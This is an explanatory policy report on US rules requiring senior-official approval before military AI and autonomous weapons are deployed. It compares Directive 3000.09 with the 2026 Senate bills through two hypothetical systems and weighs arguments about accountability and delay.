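# Senior-official approval before military AI is deployed: how it works, who should sign, and whether it creates accountability

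## What the approval is and which rules require it

Armed forces are building artificial intelligence into weapons and into the software their staffs use to choose targets. One way to control this is to require senior approval, which means that no unit may use a system until a named senior official has authorized it. The United States has the most detailed public rules and proposals of this kind.

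Two invented systems serve as examples. System A is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead and can circle for some time before it strikes. It searches an area of 20 by 20 kilometres for air-defence radars and, without further human input, attacks the ones it finds. System B is software that recommends targets to staff, who decide whether to attack.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires three of the Department's most senior officials to approve System A before development and again before it goes to the forces. System B needs no such approval because the directive covers only weapon systems. A bill that reached the Senate in June 2026 would require a senior official's written approval for both. The directive is policy, not law, and Congress has not yet enacted a requirement of senior approval for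 either system.

### Approving a system, an operation or a strike

Senior approval is easy to confuse with two decisions that come later and belong to other people.

The approval this report covers is a decision about whether to deploy a type of equipment. Officials look at the design of System A, its test results and the lawyers' review, and decide whether munitions of that design may enter service for a stated kind of mission. They may do this years before any war in which a unit launches one.

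The approving official sets limits on a weapon's use, and commanders authorise individual operations within them. An officer who orders System A launched over a particular 400 square kilometres on a particular night has to judge whether civilians are nearby, whether friendly radars are switched on in the area and whether the attack is worth the risk. The Department of Defense requires combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region of the world or a field such as cyber warfare, to use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing, its operators' training and the approval it received. Everyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon must also act "with appropriate care" and within the law of war.

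Approving a single strike means deciding to attack a particular object at a particular time. With System B, a member of staff makes that decision on the software's recommendation. With System A, nobody chooses which radar to attack once the munition is in the air, so the judgement an operator would otherwise apply to each target has to go into the approval of the system and then the launch order.

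US policy neither bans weapons like System A nor requires a person to control every attack, though people who miss these distinctions tend to believe one or the other. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), written for members of Congress, explains that the policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The directive does require that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". According to the primer, this means involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed", so a weapon that picks its own targets can meet the requirement. Senior officials can approve such a weapon. If they refuse, the directive's flow chart ends in an instruction not to develop or field it.

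Approval can be required at different points in a system's life. Directive 3000.09 requires it before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development begins at a checkpoint called Milestone B for the largest programmes and after the preliminary design review for the rest. The Department of Defense defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, or placing it into such use, as opposed to testing, exercises or experiments. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), a June 2026 bill, would require approval only before "operational deployment", meaning use of an AI system in support of a real mission or other real-world military activity.

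These triggers differ in practice. A brigade that receives System A and locks it in a depot has fielded it, since the weapon is available, but has not operationally deployed it. If a unit takes ten prototypes to a war zone and calls the trip an experiment, it is arguable whether the directive counts that as fielding, because its definition excludes experiments but includes prototypes that go into operational use. S. 4656 exempts experimentation only in "a controlled environment", which hardly describes a battlefield.

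### The kinds of system

The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does. How sophisticated the software is makes little difference.

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Target selection means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can also select and engage targets by itself, but it is designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon malfunctions. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, though it may find and track potential targets, prioritize them, time the shot and guide itself to the target on its own. Many "fire and forget" missiles are semi-autonomous.

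Whether System A is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on what counts as a specific target group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a general class of targets, such as a model of tank, does not. System A is autonomous because its operator has named only a class, air-defence radars, and left the munition to find whichever ones are there. The same airframe would be a semi-autonomous weapon if the operator had selected three located radars before launch and the munition could attack only those.

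The Congressional Research Service uses other terms for the same distinctions. It calls semi-autonomous weapons "human in the loop", operator-supervised ones "human on the loop", and fully autonomous ones "human out of the loop". It also uses "lethal autonomous weapon systems", the usual term in international talks. The directive's category is broader because it includes weapons that apply non-lethal force.

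System B is a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses, ranks or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. The directive has no category for it. S. 4656, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover it under a broader category, the high-consequence application, which is a use of AI that the Secretary of Defense designates as carrying heightened national security, operational, safety, legal or civil liberties risk. The bill requires the Secretary to designate certain uses, which include autonomous weapons and AI that supports lethal targeting decisions, including "target recommendation for lethal operations".

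Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed continuing disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. Tan favours updating the Pentagon's definitions over replacing them. S. 4656 copies the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system almost word for word. If Congress passed such a bill and the Department later changed its own wording, policy and law would describe different sets of weapons.

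### The officials

The Secretary of Defense, a civilian, heads the Department, and the Deputy Secretary is second in command. Deputy Secretaries approved both versions of Directive 3000.09, and the Deputy Secretary may waive the senior review for urgent military need.

The Under Secretaries rank below them and are civilian appointees who each run one large part of the Department's business. The Under Secretary for Policy oversees defence policy and receives the requests for approval. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees new technology and the testing done during development. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment oversees the purchase and upkeep of equipment. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is the second-highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces and deputy to the Chairman, who is the President's principal military adviser.

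The directive requires one approval before development and another before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the second. None of these officials commands forces in operations, so the people who approve System A are never the ones who order its launch.

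### From the 2012 directive to the 2026 bills

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, which required senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Kathleen Hicks, a later Deputy Secretary, approved the replacement that took effect on 25 January 2023. That version tied the review to the AI ethical principles the Department had adopted in February 2020. It also set up a working group of officials to support the reviewers and advise the armed services on whether a given weapon needs review. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the review has been used. In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the United States was not known to have lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory.

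Congress began paying much more attention to the subject in 2026, after a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic was willing to supply the Pentagon but ruled out two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and killing without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted every lawful use, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. By late February it had given Anthropic an ultimatum. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) explains the ultimatum and the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a security risk, and a contract worth $200 million collapsed. A federal judge ruled for the company and called its treatment retaliation, but a federal appeals court upheld the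 blacklisting, as reported on 25 September in Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

That dispute bears on senior approval only indirectly, because it did not create or change any rule on it. A limit on autonomous killing that exists only in a supplier's terms lasts only as long as the Department keeps buying from that supplier. Senators began to propose limits that would not depend on a supplier.

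Their bills came between March and June 2026, most of them in a single week. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656 on 2 June. Senator Mark Kelly introduced *S. 4682* (2026), on human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons, on 4 June. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, on design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, on 8 June. Senator Elissa Slotkin also had a proposal. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the most far-reaching bill, also on 8 June. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy.

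In the same week, a presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered an updated version of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The memorandum's general purpose was to get the armed forces and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). This might mean that an updated review would be lighter, but that is a guess.

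The Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would turn the directive's existing senior review from policy into law. The committee finished the bill on 10 June and approved it by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the provisions on autonomy largely follow the Coons-Reed bill, with substantial parts of Kelly's, and that the Republican majority accepted them into the base text. A local report, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), gives Kelly more of the credit and describes a provision that he added.

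The committee's framework would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, that systems keep records of target selection, and that the Department keep a repository of failures and near misses. The bill would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and would ban applying lethal force with AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying*, 2026).

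The House was more concerned with systems like System B. A subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed a section on updating policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the Pentagon would have to write or revise guidelines for AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force, including target development. These guidelines would cover System B but would not necessarily require anyone to sign off on it.

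The Senate bill, S. 4784, then stalled on 14 July, when a motion to end debate on whether to take it up failed by 50 votes to 46, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). Such motions need 60 votes to pass. The House passed its own bill on 22 July. Negotiators worked from the House bill and the Senate committee's bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the agreed text on 8 December.

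### What is binding in December 2026

A directive is a policy that the Department's officials and officers must obey, but the Department can change it without a vote in Congress. A statute binds the Department until Congress changes it, while a bill has no legal force until it is enacted. Grouped by type, the US instruments affect the two example systems as follows.

| Instrument | Kind | Standing | System A | System B |
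|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) | Policy | In force unless the Department has replaced it | Two senior approvals | Outside its scope |
| Defence acts for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Law | In force | Reports to Congress only | No senior approval |
| Presidential memorandum, 5 June 2026 | Order within the executive branch | Deadline passed on 3 September; outcome unconfirmed | Depends on the update | Depends on the update |
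| S. 4656 (Gillibrand) | Bill | Referred to committee on 2 June | Written approval before operational deployment | Written approval before operational deployment |
| S. 4784 (Senate committee's defence bill) | Bill | Never passed the Senate; fed into the negotiated text | Would make the existing review law | Human-judgment rules; no known senior approval |
| Negotiated defence bill for fiscal 2027 | Bill | Released 8 December; not yet law | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

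Three provisions of the defence acts already in force require the Department to inform Congress, but none requires the approval itself. Section 251 of the fiscal 2024 act requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, with a description and reasons. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service describes both. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act adds reports on waivers of the directive, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, a weaker source than the act itself. Under these provisions, the Department could abolish the senior review and still comply by reporting the change.

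It is unconfirmed whether the Department has issued the updated directive. No report of one has surfaced, but this is weak evidence that none exists. If the Department changed the directive on the September deadline, Section 251 would have required the Secretary to notify the committees by early October, but that notice need not be made public. The January 2023 text is the latest version whose terms are certain, and anyone relying on it should first check for a replacement.

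It is also unclear whether the negotiated defence bill keeps the Senate committee's provisions on autonomous weapons. Judging by their titles, the most relevant sections of the committee's version, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), seem to be 1647, on policy for acquiring autonomous weapons and AI, 1651, on guidance and prohibitions for certain AI, and 1653, on human oversight of the use of force. The negotiated version, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on operational autonomy for unmanned surface vessels in its research title. That section concerns equipment, and is little evidence about the use-of-force provisions, which came much later in the committee's bill. The committee's announcement of 8 December doesn't list what survived either. Negotiators often drop or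 rewrite what a committee approved, so the June vote is poor evidence either way.

If the bill becomes law with the codified review in it, System A will need senior approval regardless of what the next version of the directive requires, and only Congress will be able to remove the requirement. Otherwise, the approval will still depend on a policy that the Department can change and that the President has ordered it to change.

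## Why a senior official, and the objection that it costs time

The case for requiring senior approval by law depends on what that approval adds. Directive 3000.09 also requires rigorous testing of semi-autonomous weapons, which don't need an Under Secretary's approval, so the need for testing can't by itself explain why other weapons do.

The people behind these rules have said more about why a review should exist than about why such senior officials should conduct it. The directive's stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on the wrong target. Senator Gillibrand wants human beings, "not unaccountable machines", to make the most critical decisions (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee lists the review in its defence bill summary but gives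 no reason for it. Most of the case for seniority therefore has to come from how the review works. Supporters also hope a signature will make someone answerable afterwards, but whether it does is a separate question from whether it improves the decision.

### What a senior signature adds

One effect of requiring senior approval is that programme staff have to produce evidence. Before System A enters formal development, the three officials must verify that its design and intended use account for risks to things that are not targets. Airports also have radars, so someone on the programme has to work out and write down how the munition will distinguish an airport's radar from an air-defence battery's. Staff have little reason to submit a file without that answer, because an Under Secretary's office will probably send it back.

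Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that receives these requests, told Breaking Defense and other reporters in 2023 that a working group would "put the paper package together" and the senior reviewers would make the decision.

Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the purchasing process under that directive did not require programmes to check whether they needed senior review. The 2023 version instructs the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment to add this step, so that programmes claiming an exemption from review must document it before formal development and again before fielding.

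All this is an argument from incentives. Testing it would require comparing the files on reviewed weapons with those on exempt ones.

The review also brings in people who did not build the weapon. The working group includes the Department's lawyers, its AI office, its operational testers and several branches of the Joint Staff, among them planners and communications and cyber specialists. A programme team that has spent years on System A may not want to ask what it does when an enemy jams it or uses decoys, and outsiders have less to lose by asking. The group decides nothing, and Scharre calls its wide membership fairly typical of how the Pentagon works. The Coons-Reed bill would create a similar group by law to support senior review and develop safety standards, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026).

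The best argument for seniority is that deciding how much risk to accept requires political judgment. Under the directive, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to zero. A test engineer can estimate how often System A will attack the wrong radar, but engineering can't settle whether one wrong attack in 200 is acceptable. The wrong radar might belong to a neutral neighbour, and attacking it might bring that country into the war. Somebody with political authority ought to weigh that risk, which is presumably why the Under Secretary for Policy takes part in both approvals.

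S. 4656 follows similar reasoning. It would let the Secretary of Defense add any category of AI use that presents a material risk of death, unlawful force or "strategic surprise" if the system fails or is misused. Gillibrand has also demanded an investigation into a suspected US strike that killed more than 100 children at an Iranian girls' school in February, and into whether AI helped select the target. The strike shows how much harm a single choice of target can do, but unless AI is found to have played a part, it is not evidence that requiring approval for the software would have prevented those deaths.

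Finally, all three officials must approve System A, so any one of them can stop it. A general can overrule a colonel who doubts a popular weapon, but few people can overrule the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A veto matters only if officials are willing to use it, though, and neither Scharre nor Horowitz describes a case in which one did.

According to her office's announcement, Gillibrand's bill would generally prohibit autonomous weapons, with exceptions for non-lethal systems and for operator-supervised systems used in local defence, such as intercepting missiles. System A fits neither exception, so an official would have no discretion to approve it. The written approval would matter mainly for the excepted weapons and for software like System B.

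### The case against waiting

Suppose System A has passed its tests while aircrews are dying in attacks on radars that it could destroy. Three very busy officials must each find time to read the file and agree. If that takes three months, crews face those radars for three more months, and nobody will connect their deaths to the delay. If the officials approve System A quickly and it hits an airport, everyone will ask who signed. Each official therefore has good reason to ask for one more test.

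Rivals may not wait either. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June order to update the directive, President Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. He wrote that competitors had meanwhile kept deploying AI and autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. He told the national security agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

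The memorandum does not name senior review as one of those barriers. It also calls for rigorous testing and oversight, and it orders the directive to be updated rather than repealed. It gives no example of a weapon that bureaucracy delayed and no figure for the time lost, so on this point it shows little beyond what the administration believes.

Pentagon leaders have made the same complaint about buying weapons in general. In September 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare. The command is meant to address an acquisition system that lags behind technological change, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*.

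The objection is stronger against S. 4656 than against the directive. The directive requires senior officials to review only a limited set of weapons. The bill would add targeting software, many cyber operations and other uses, and nobody below an Under Secretary or the Vice Chairman could sign for any of them. A few offices could then face a long queue. Even under the directive, System A would have to go through both reviews again if its algorithms or targets changed enough.

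A review can also cause delay by discouraging people from starting. A programme manager who expects two reviews, with three people able to stop the weapon at each, can take an easier option, such as building a semi-autonomous version, which needs no senior approval. Even starting was hard under the 2012 directive because, Scharre writes, it was unclear where to ask whether a weapon needed review.

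This part of the objection is the hardest to check, since a weapon that nobody proposed leaves no record. The Congressional Research Service has said that the United States was not known to have lethal autonomous weapons, but that may be because the review discouraged proposals, because the technology was immature, or because the weapons were secret. If the review leads some designers to keep an operator choosing the targets, many of its supporters would count that as a success.

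### The counter-drone memos

The Pentagon's most specific recent action against slow approvals concerns weapons that shoot down or disable drones. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a five-page memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. The memo addresses laborious safety reviews and delays in obtaining radio frequencies, and it requires the officials who approve requests to treat delay as an operational risk.

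The memo also orders a single process for granting authority to operate, the security permission a system needs before it can run on military networks. The goal is to cut the wait from months to days or weeks for systems that have already passed testing. The "months" figure is a rough description of current practice, not a measured average.

A corrected version followed on 5 November. According to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". They must report each one to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. The corrections mostly concerned which lawyers handle which tasks. Legal reviews remain, and completed ones go to the Department's General Counsel through the task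 force's legal adviser.

The "risk of inaction" entry is a sensible response to officials who always want one more test, because it records the risk of waiting. It also makes refusal harder, because an official who says no must report a risk to the task force, while Vincent describes no matching entry for an official who approves a weapon that later fails. The Senate committee's proposed repository of failures and near misses would help fill that gap. With both sets of records, the Department could start to compare the harm from waiting with the harm from approving too soon.

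Neither of Vincent's articles mentions Directive 3000.09, and many counter-drone weapons don't need its senior approval. The directive exempts, for example, operator-supervised weapons that defend a base against a swarm of drones, and some non-lethal systems. So the memos are good evidence that the Pentagon considers its approvals too slow, but we can learn very little from them about the senior review of a weapon like System A. If Hegseth extended the same reporting rule to that review, he would probably weaken the officials' power to refuse.

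### How long the review takes

The June memorandum, Scharre's notes on the directive and Vincent's articles on the counter-drone memos give no figure for how long a senior review takes. Without one, readers cannot tell whether the signature adds a week or a year to a programme that may last several years.

The yearly report to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons could help show how long approval takes. When Congress was finishing the law that requires the report, DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Secretary would have to list the weapons approved under the directive, those granted waivers and those still under review, with dates for the approvals and waivers. A weapon listed as under review on 31 December and approved on 31 March would have waited at least three months. The report would be more useful if it also gave the date each request arrived.

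S. 4656 would require the Secretary to notify Congress at least 15 days before the first operational deployment of each category of high-consequence application, with a faster route for extraordinary circumstances. A second targeting program in the same category would not necessarily trigger another wait.

Some delays blamed on approvals may have other causes. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the proposed funding of its operational testing office by two-thirds. The Senate committee's bill would make that office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against realistic opponents. If too few testers are available, System A's test results will be delayed however quickly the officials sign. According to Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, lawmakers also worry that the Pentagon has not used the flexible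 purchasing powers it already has. Removing a requirement would not make the Pentagon use those powers.

### The replies

Much of the review can happen while engineers are still working. Suppose testing System A takes 18 months and assembling the file takes four. If staff start on the file when testing ends, approval adds at least four months. If they start in month 12 and insert the last results as they arrive, it adds only the time officials need to read the file and decide.

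The directive allows for this. A programme can ask the working group early whether its weapon needs approval and which problems the reviewers are likely to raise. But formal development can't begin until the first approval arrives, and the second approval has to wait for the final test results. The rules show that parallel review is possible, but not how often programmes manage it.

Another reply is that rushing a weapon saves no time if troops then refuse to use it. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* quotes Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, as saying that people need confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". This is a commander's view of what AI must achieve, and it isn't an example of troops abandoning a weapon. The reply is plausible, but it supports good testing more directly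 than it supports a senior signature, and it helps the case for the signature only if programmes would otherwise skip the tests.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand raised a similar worry in February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. She asked why the Department wanted to deploy autonomous weapons with an AI model "neither designed nor ready" for that purpose (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand Statement On Secretary Hegseth’s Rejection Of AI Guardrails*, 2026). A senior reviewer could ask a programme the same question before deployment, while the decision can still be changed.

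Supporters of the bills also argue that clear rules speed adoption. Gillibrand presents hers as "clear rules of the road" that would not stifle technology. Coons and Reed describe theirs as a framework to guide "rapid adoption" while putting safety first (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards*, 2026). The Senate committee apparently sees no conflict either, since the bill that would write the review into law also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. Becca Wasser of Bloomberg Economics, quoted in Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI*, expects guidelines to help AI companies concentrate on the best uses. These are opinions and predictions, mostly from people promoting a bill.

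Scharre's account of the 2012 directive is better evidence, though indirect. Programmes had to pass a review but had no clear way to begin it, and the term "specific target group", which helps determine whether a weapon is autonomous, caused considerable confusion. The 2023 version named an office to receive requests, defined the term and added a flow chart. Scharre infers that people inside the Department had been asking for such guidance. Nobody in this debate has offered figures showing that reviews went faster afterwards, but a programme could plausibly lose months to a rule its staff did not understand. The disagreement over definitions that Tan describes could still cause such delays.

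## Deciding whether a system needs approval

Before staff assemble a file for the senior officials, somebody has to decide whether the weapon needs their approval. The Department of Defense leaves this decision mostly to the organisation that wants the weapon. The secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, the head of Special Operations Command and the directors of the defence agencies must submit every weapon that needs approval. Directive 3000.09 includes a one-page flow chart to help them identify these weapons.

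### The directive's flow chart

The chart applies only to equipment that Directive 3000.09 covers. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes anything that is not a weapon system, such as System B. An unarmed reconnaissance drone is excluded even if it chooses for itself what to photograph.

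For all other proposed weapons, the decision depends on four questions. If the answer to any of them is yes, the weapon follows the ordinary purchasing rules, which still include testing and legal review. If all four answers are no, it goes to the senior officials for approval.

Under the chart's first question, a weapon needs no new approval if an earlier senior approval already covers it or if it is only semi-autonomous. The directive's text exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A missile that can be switched to hunt autonomously therefore needs approval even if its crews expect to leave that mode off. The chart is looser because it exempts any weapon "only intended to be used" as semi-autonomous, so a weapon with a dormant autonomous mode might be exempt under the chart but not under the text. The text should prevail,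 because the directive presents the chart only as an aid.

The next exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft, against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. A ship's defensive gun is the usual example. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn note in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published in October 2026, that the Navy's Close-In Weapon System dates from the 1980s and can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. To qualify, a weapon must defend locally, its operator must be able to stop it, and its targets must be materiel (equipment, not people). A sentry gun that picks out approaching infantry therefore doesn't qualify.

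Operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels are also exempt. The directive does not require the attack to be fast or massive in this case, so this exemption is looser than the one for crewed ships, even though there is nobody aboard to protect. The last exemption covers weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as a jammer that chooses which drone's radio link to disrupt.

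System A gets four noes because it has no earlier approval, finds its own targets, attacks instead of defending, and carries a warhead. Gregory Allen describes a real counterpart, the Israeli Harpy, in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In its autonomous mode, the Harpy circles over a region for up to nine hours, waits for a signal that matches its library of enemy radars, and attacks the source. The design is decades old, and Allen uses it to show that a weapon can be highly autonomous without machine learning, the technique behind most of what people now call AI. The directive would require senior approval for the United States to field something like the Harpy, but not for it to field the newest AI targeting software.

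### Asking the working group

When it is unclear whether a system needs approval, the Department of Defense lets representatives of the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies consult the working group that supports the senior reviewers. The other combatant commands are not on this list, although their units might well want to adapt a weapon during a war. Instead, the directive prohibits combatant commanders from using or modifying a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions without specific approval.

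Asking the working group for advice is optional. A programme manager who is confident that a weapon is exempt is supposed to record that conclusion, but the directive does not require the manager to send the record to the group. The group therefore hears mainly from people who already have doubts. The managers who most need a second opinion may be those who have no doubts, perhaps because the delivery date is close. Sending every exemption record to the group, and having it check a sample, would take little work and would not delay weapons that are clearly exempt.

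### What the 2026 bills would cover

Senator Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, begins from a list of uses. The Secretary of Defense would have to designate these six categories as high-consequence, and an application in any of them would need a senior official's signature before operational deployment:

- AI that selects targets for a nuclear weapon, or carries out its launch or detonation
- AI that supports lethal targeting decisions, including by combining intelligence or recommending targets
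- AI that supports cyber operations likely to have effects outside the Department's own systems
- autonomous weapons, including operator-supervised ones
- AI that analyses individual Americans inside the United States
- any other use the Secretary designates because malfunction or misuse would carry a material risk of serious harm, such as death or major mission failure

Later provisions of S. 4656 would ban the nuclear uses on this list outright, along with most autonomous weapons and much of the domestic analysis. No official could authorise an AI system to select nuclear targets, so the approval requirement for nuclear uses would have no practical effect unless Congress relaxed the ban. The Senate committee's defence bill has a narrower nuclear ban, which the Arms Control Association points out does not cover targeting.

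The exceptions to the autonomous weapons ban in Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, resemble the directive's exemptions but give a programme less relief. An exempt gun needs no senior approval under the directive, whereas an exception under the bill would only lift the ban. The ship's gun would still be an autonomous weapon, so it would need senior approval, and the Secretary would also have to certify that it met a list of conditions. The bill also leaves out the directive's exemption for protecting uncrewed vessels, so the Navy could keep the gun on a destroyer but could not, in general, put it on an uncrewed patrol boat to protect the boat itself.

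Read literally, the certification rule would also cover ordinary semi-autonomous missiles, because the bill lists them among the exceptions to its ban and requires certification for every system on that list. This may be a drafting mistake, since the ban covers only autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones needed no exception. If the wording became law, the Secretary would have to certify a large share of the country's guided weapons.

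Senators Coons and Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (S. 4707) instead sorts systems by what happens if they fail. A weapon is Level 1 if failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and Level 2 if the risk is moderate to high. AI software is Level 2 if its failure would "severely affect" the Department's ability to perform the mission the software serves, or if it uses certain legally protected personal data. Software that schedules fuel deliveries for a large offensive could therefore be Level 2 even if it has no connection to a weapon.

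The Coons-Reed bill would require senior review of any autonomous weapon or AI capability that the Department is developing or fielding, whatever its level. On this reading, an Under Secretary would have to review nearly all of the Department's AI, including a program that sorts email. For software, the only stated consequence of Level 2 is a privacy assessment.

One of the bill's exceptions may undo this. The exceptions apply to "categories of autonomous weapon systems", yet one item on the list is systems "that are not weapon systems", wording that also appears in the directive. If that item exempts all software that is not a weapon, System B is exempt from review and the bill's rules for AI software lose most of their effect. If it exempts only autonomous weapons, it exempts nothing, because every autonomous weapon is a weapon. Lawyers usually avoid a reading that leaves part of a statute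 without effect, but both readings come close to doing that, so it is unclear whether System B needs approval under the bill as introduced.

### Autonomy or consequences

The directive and the bills differ because their drafters disagree about what makes a system dangerous enough to need senior approval. The directive is based on autonomy, so its test is whether a person or the system selects the target. Gillibrand, Coons and Reed also wanted to cover systems whose failure would do great harm, even if a person makes the final decision.

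Autonomy is easier to check early than consequences are. At the design stage, engineers know whether an operator will pick each target, but not how often the weapon will fail or what it will hit when it does. A rule based on consequences needs an estimate of both, and the first estimate will probably come from a programme office that would prefer a low one.

But autonomy is a poor measure of harm. Suppose a brigade launches 20 System A munitions in a week and one attack in 200 hits the wrong object, so the expected number of wrong attacks is 0.1. In the same week, System B recommends 300 targets a day, 2 per cent of them wrong, and staff catch nine errors in ten. That makes 2,100 recommendations, 42 errors and about four wrong attacks. These numbers are invented, and others could reverse the result, but a human check does not make software safe if the software makes enough recommendations.

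Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz and Kahn distinguish choosing targets, where software may recommend and people decide, from the later use of a weapon against a target. They place decision-support systems in the first category and say they "are not weapon systems". They mention the Maven Smart System, which US Central Command used in Operation Epic Fury and which is a real counterpart to System B. Their distinction is a good reason not to test System B against rules written for munitions, but it does not rule out review by a senior official. A separate review could look at matters that hardly arise with System A, such as how often staff reject a recommendation and how long they spend on each one.

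S. 4656 mixes the two approaches. Five of its categories name a technology or a use, and only the last depends on an estimate of harm. Naming uses works well for System B, which exists to recommend targets, but less well for a general-purpose language model. A model that drafts convoy schedules falls into none of the named categories, but it would need a signature if an officer asked it to rank buildings to bomb, because it would then be supporting lethal targeting. The bill's definition of a high-consequence application mentions decision support in time-sensitive operations and mission-critical logistics, but neither is among the mandatory categories, so the Secretary could leave both out.

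| Case | Directive 3000.09 | S. 4656 | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Three signatures before development and three before fielding | Barred unless Congress approves it by name | Review required |
| System B | No senior approval | One signature | Unclear |
| Ship's defensive gun, operator-supervised | Exempt | One signature, plus the Secretary's certification | Exempt |
| General-purpose language model used in planning | No senior approval | One signature if it supports lethal targeting or the Secretary designates the use | Unclear |
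| Semi-autonomous missile given an autonomous mode | Same as System A, unless the new mode fits an exemption | Barred like System A, unless the new mode fits an exception | Review required, unless the new mode fits an exception |

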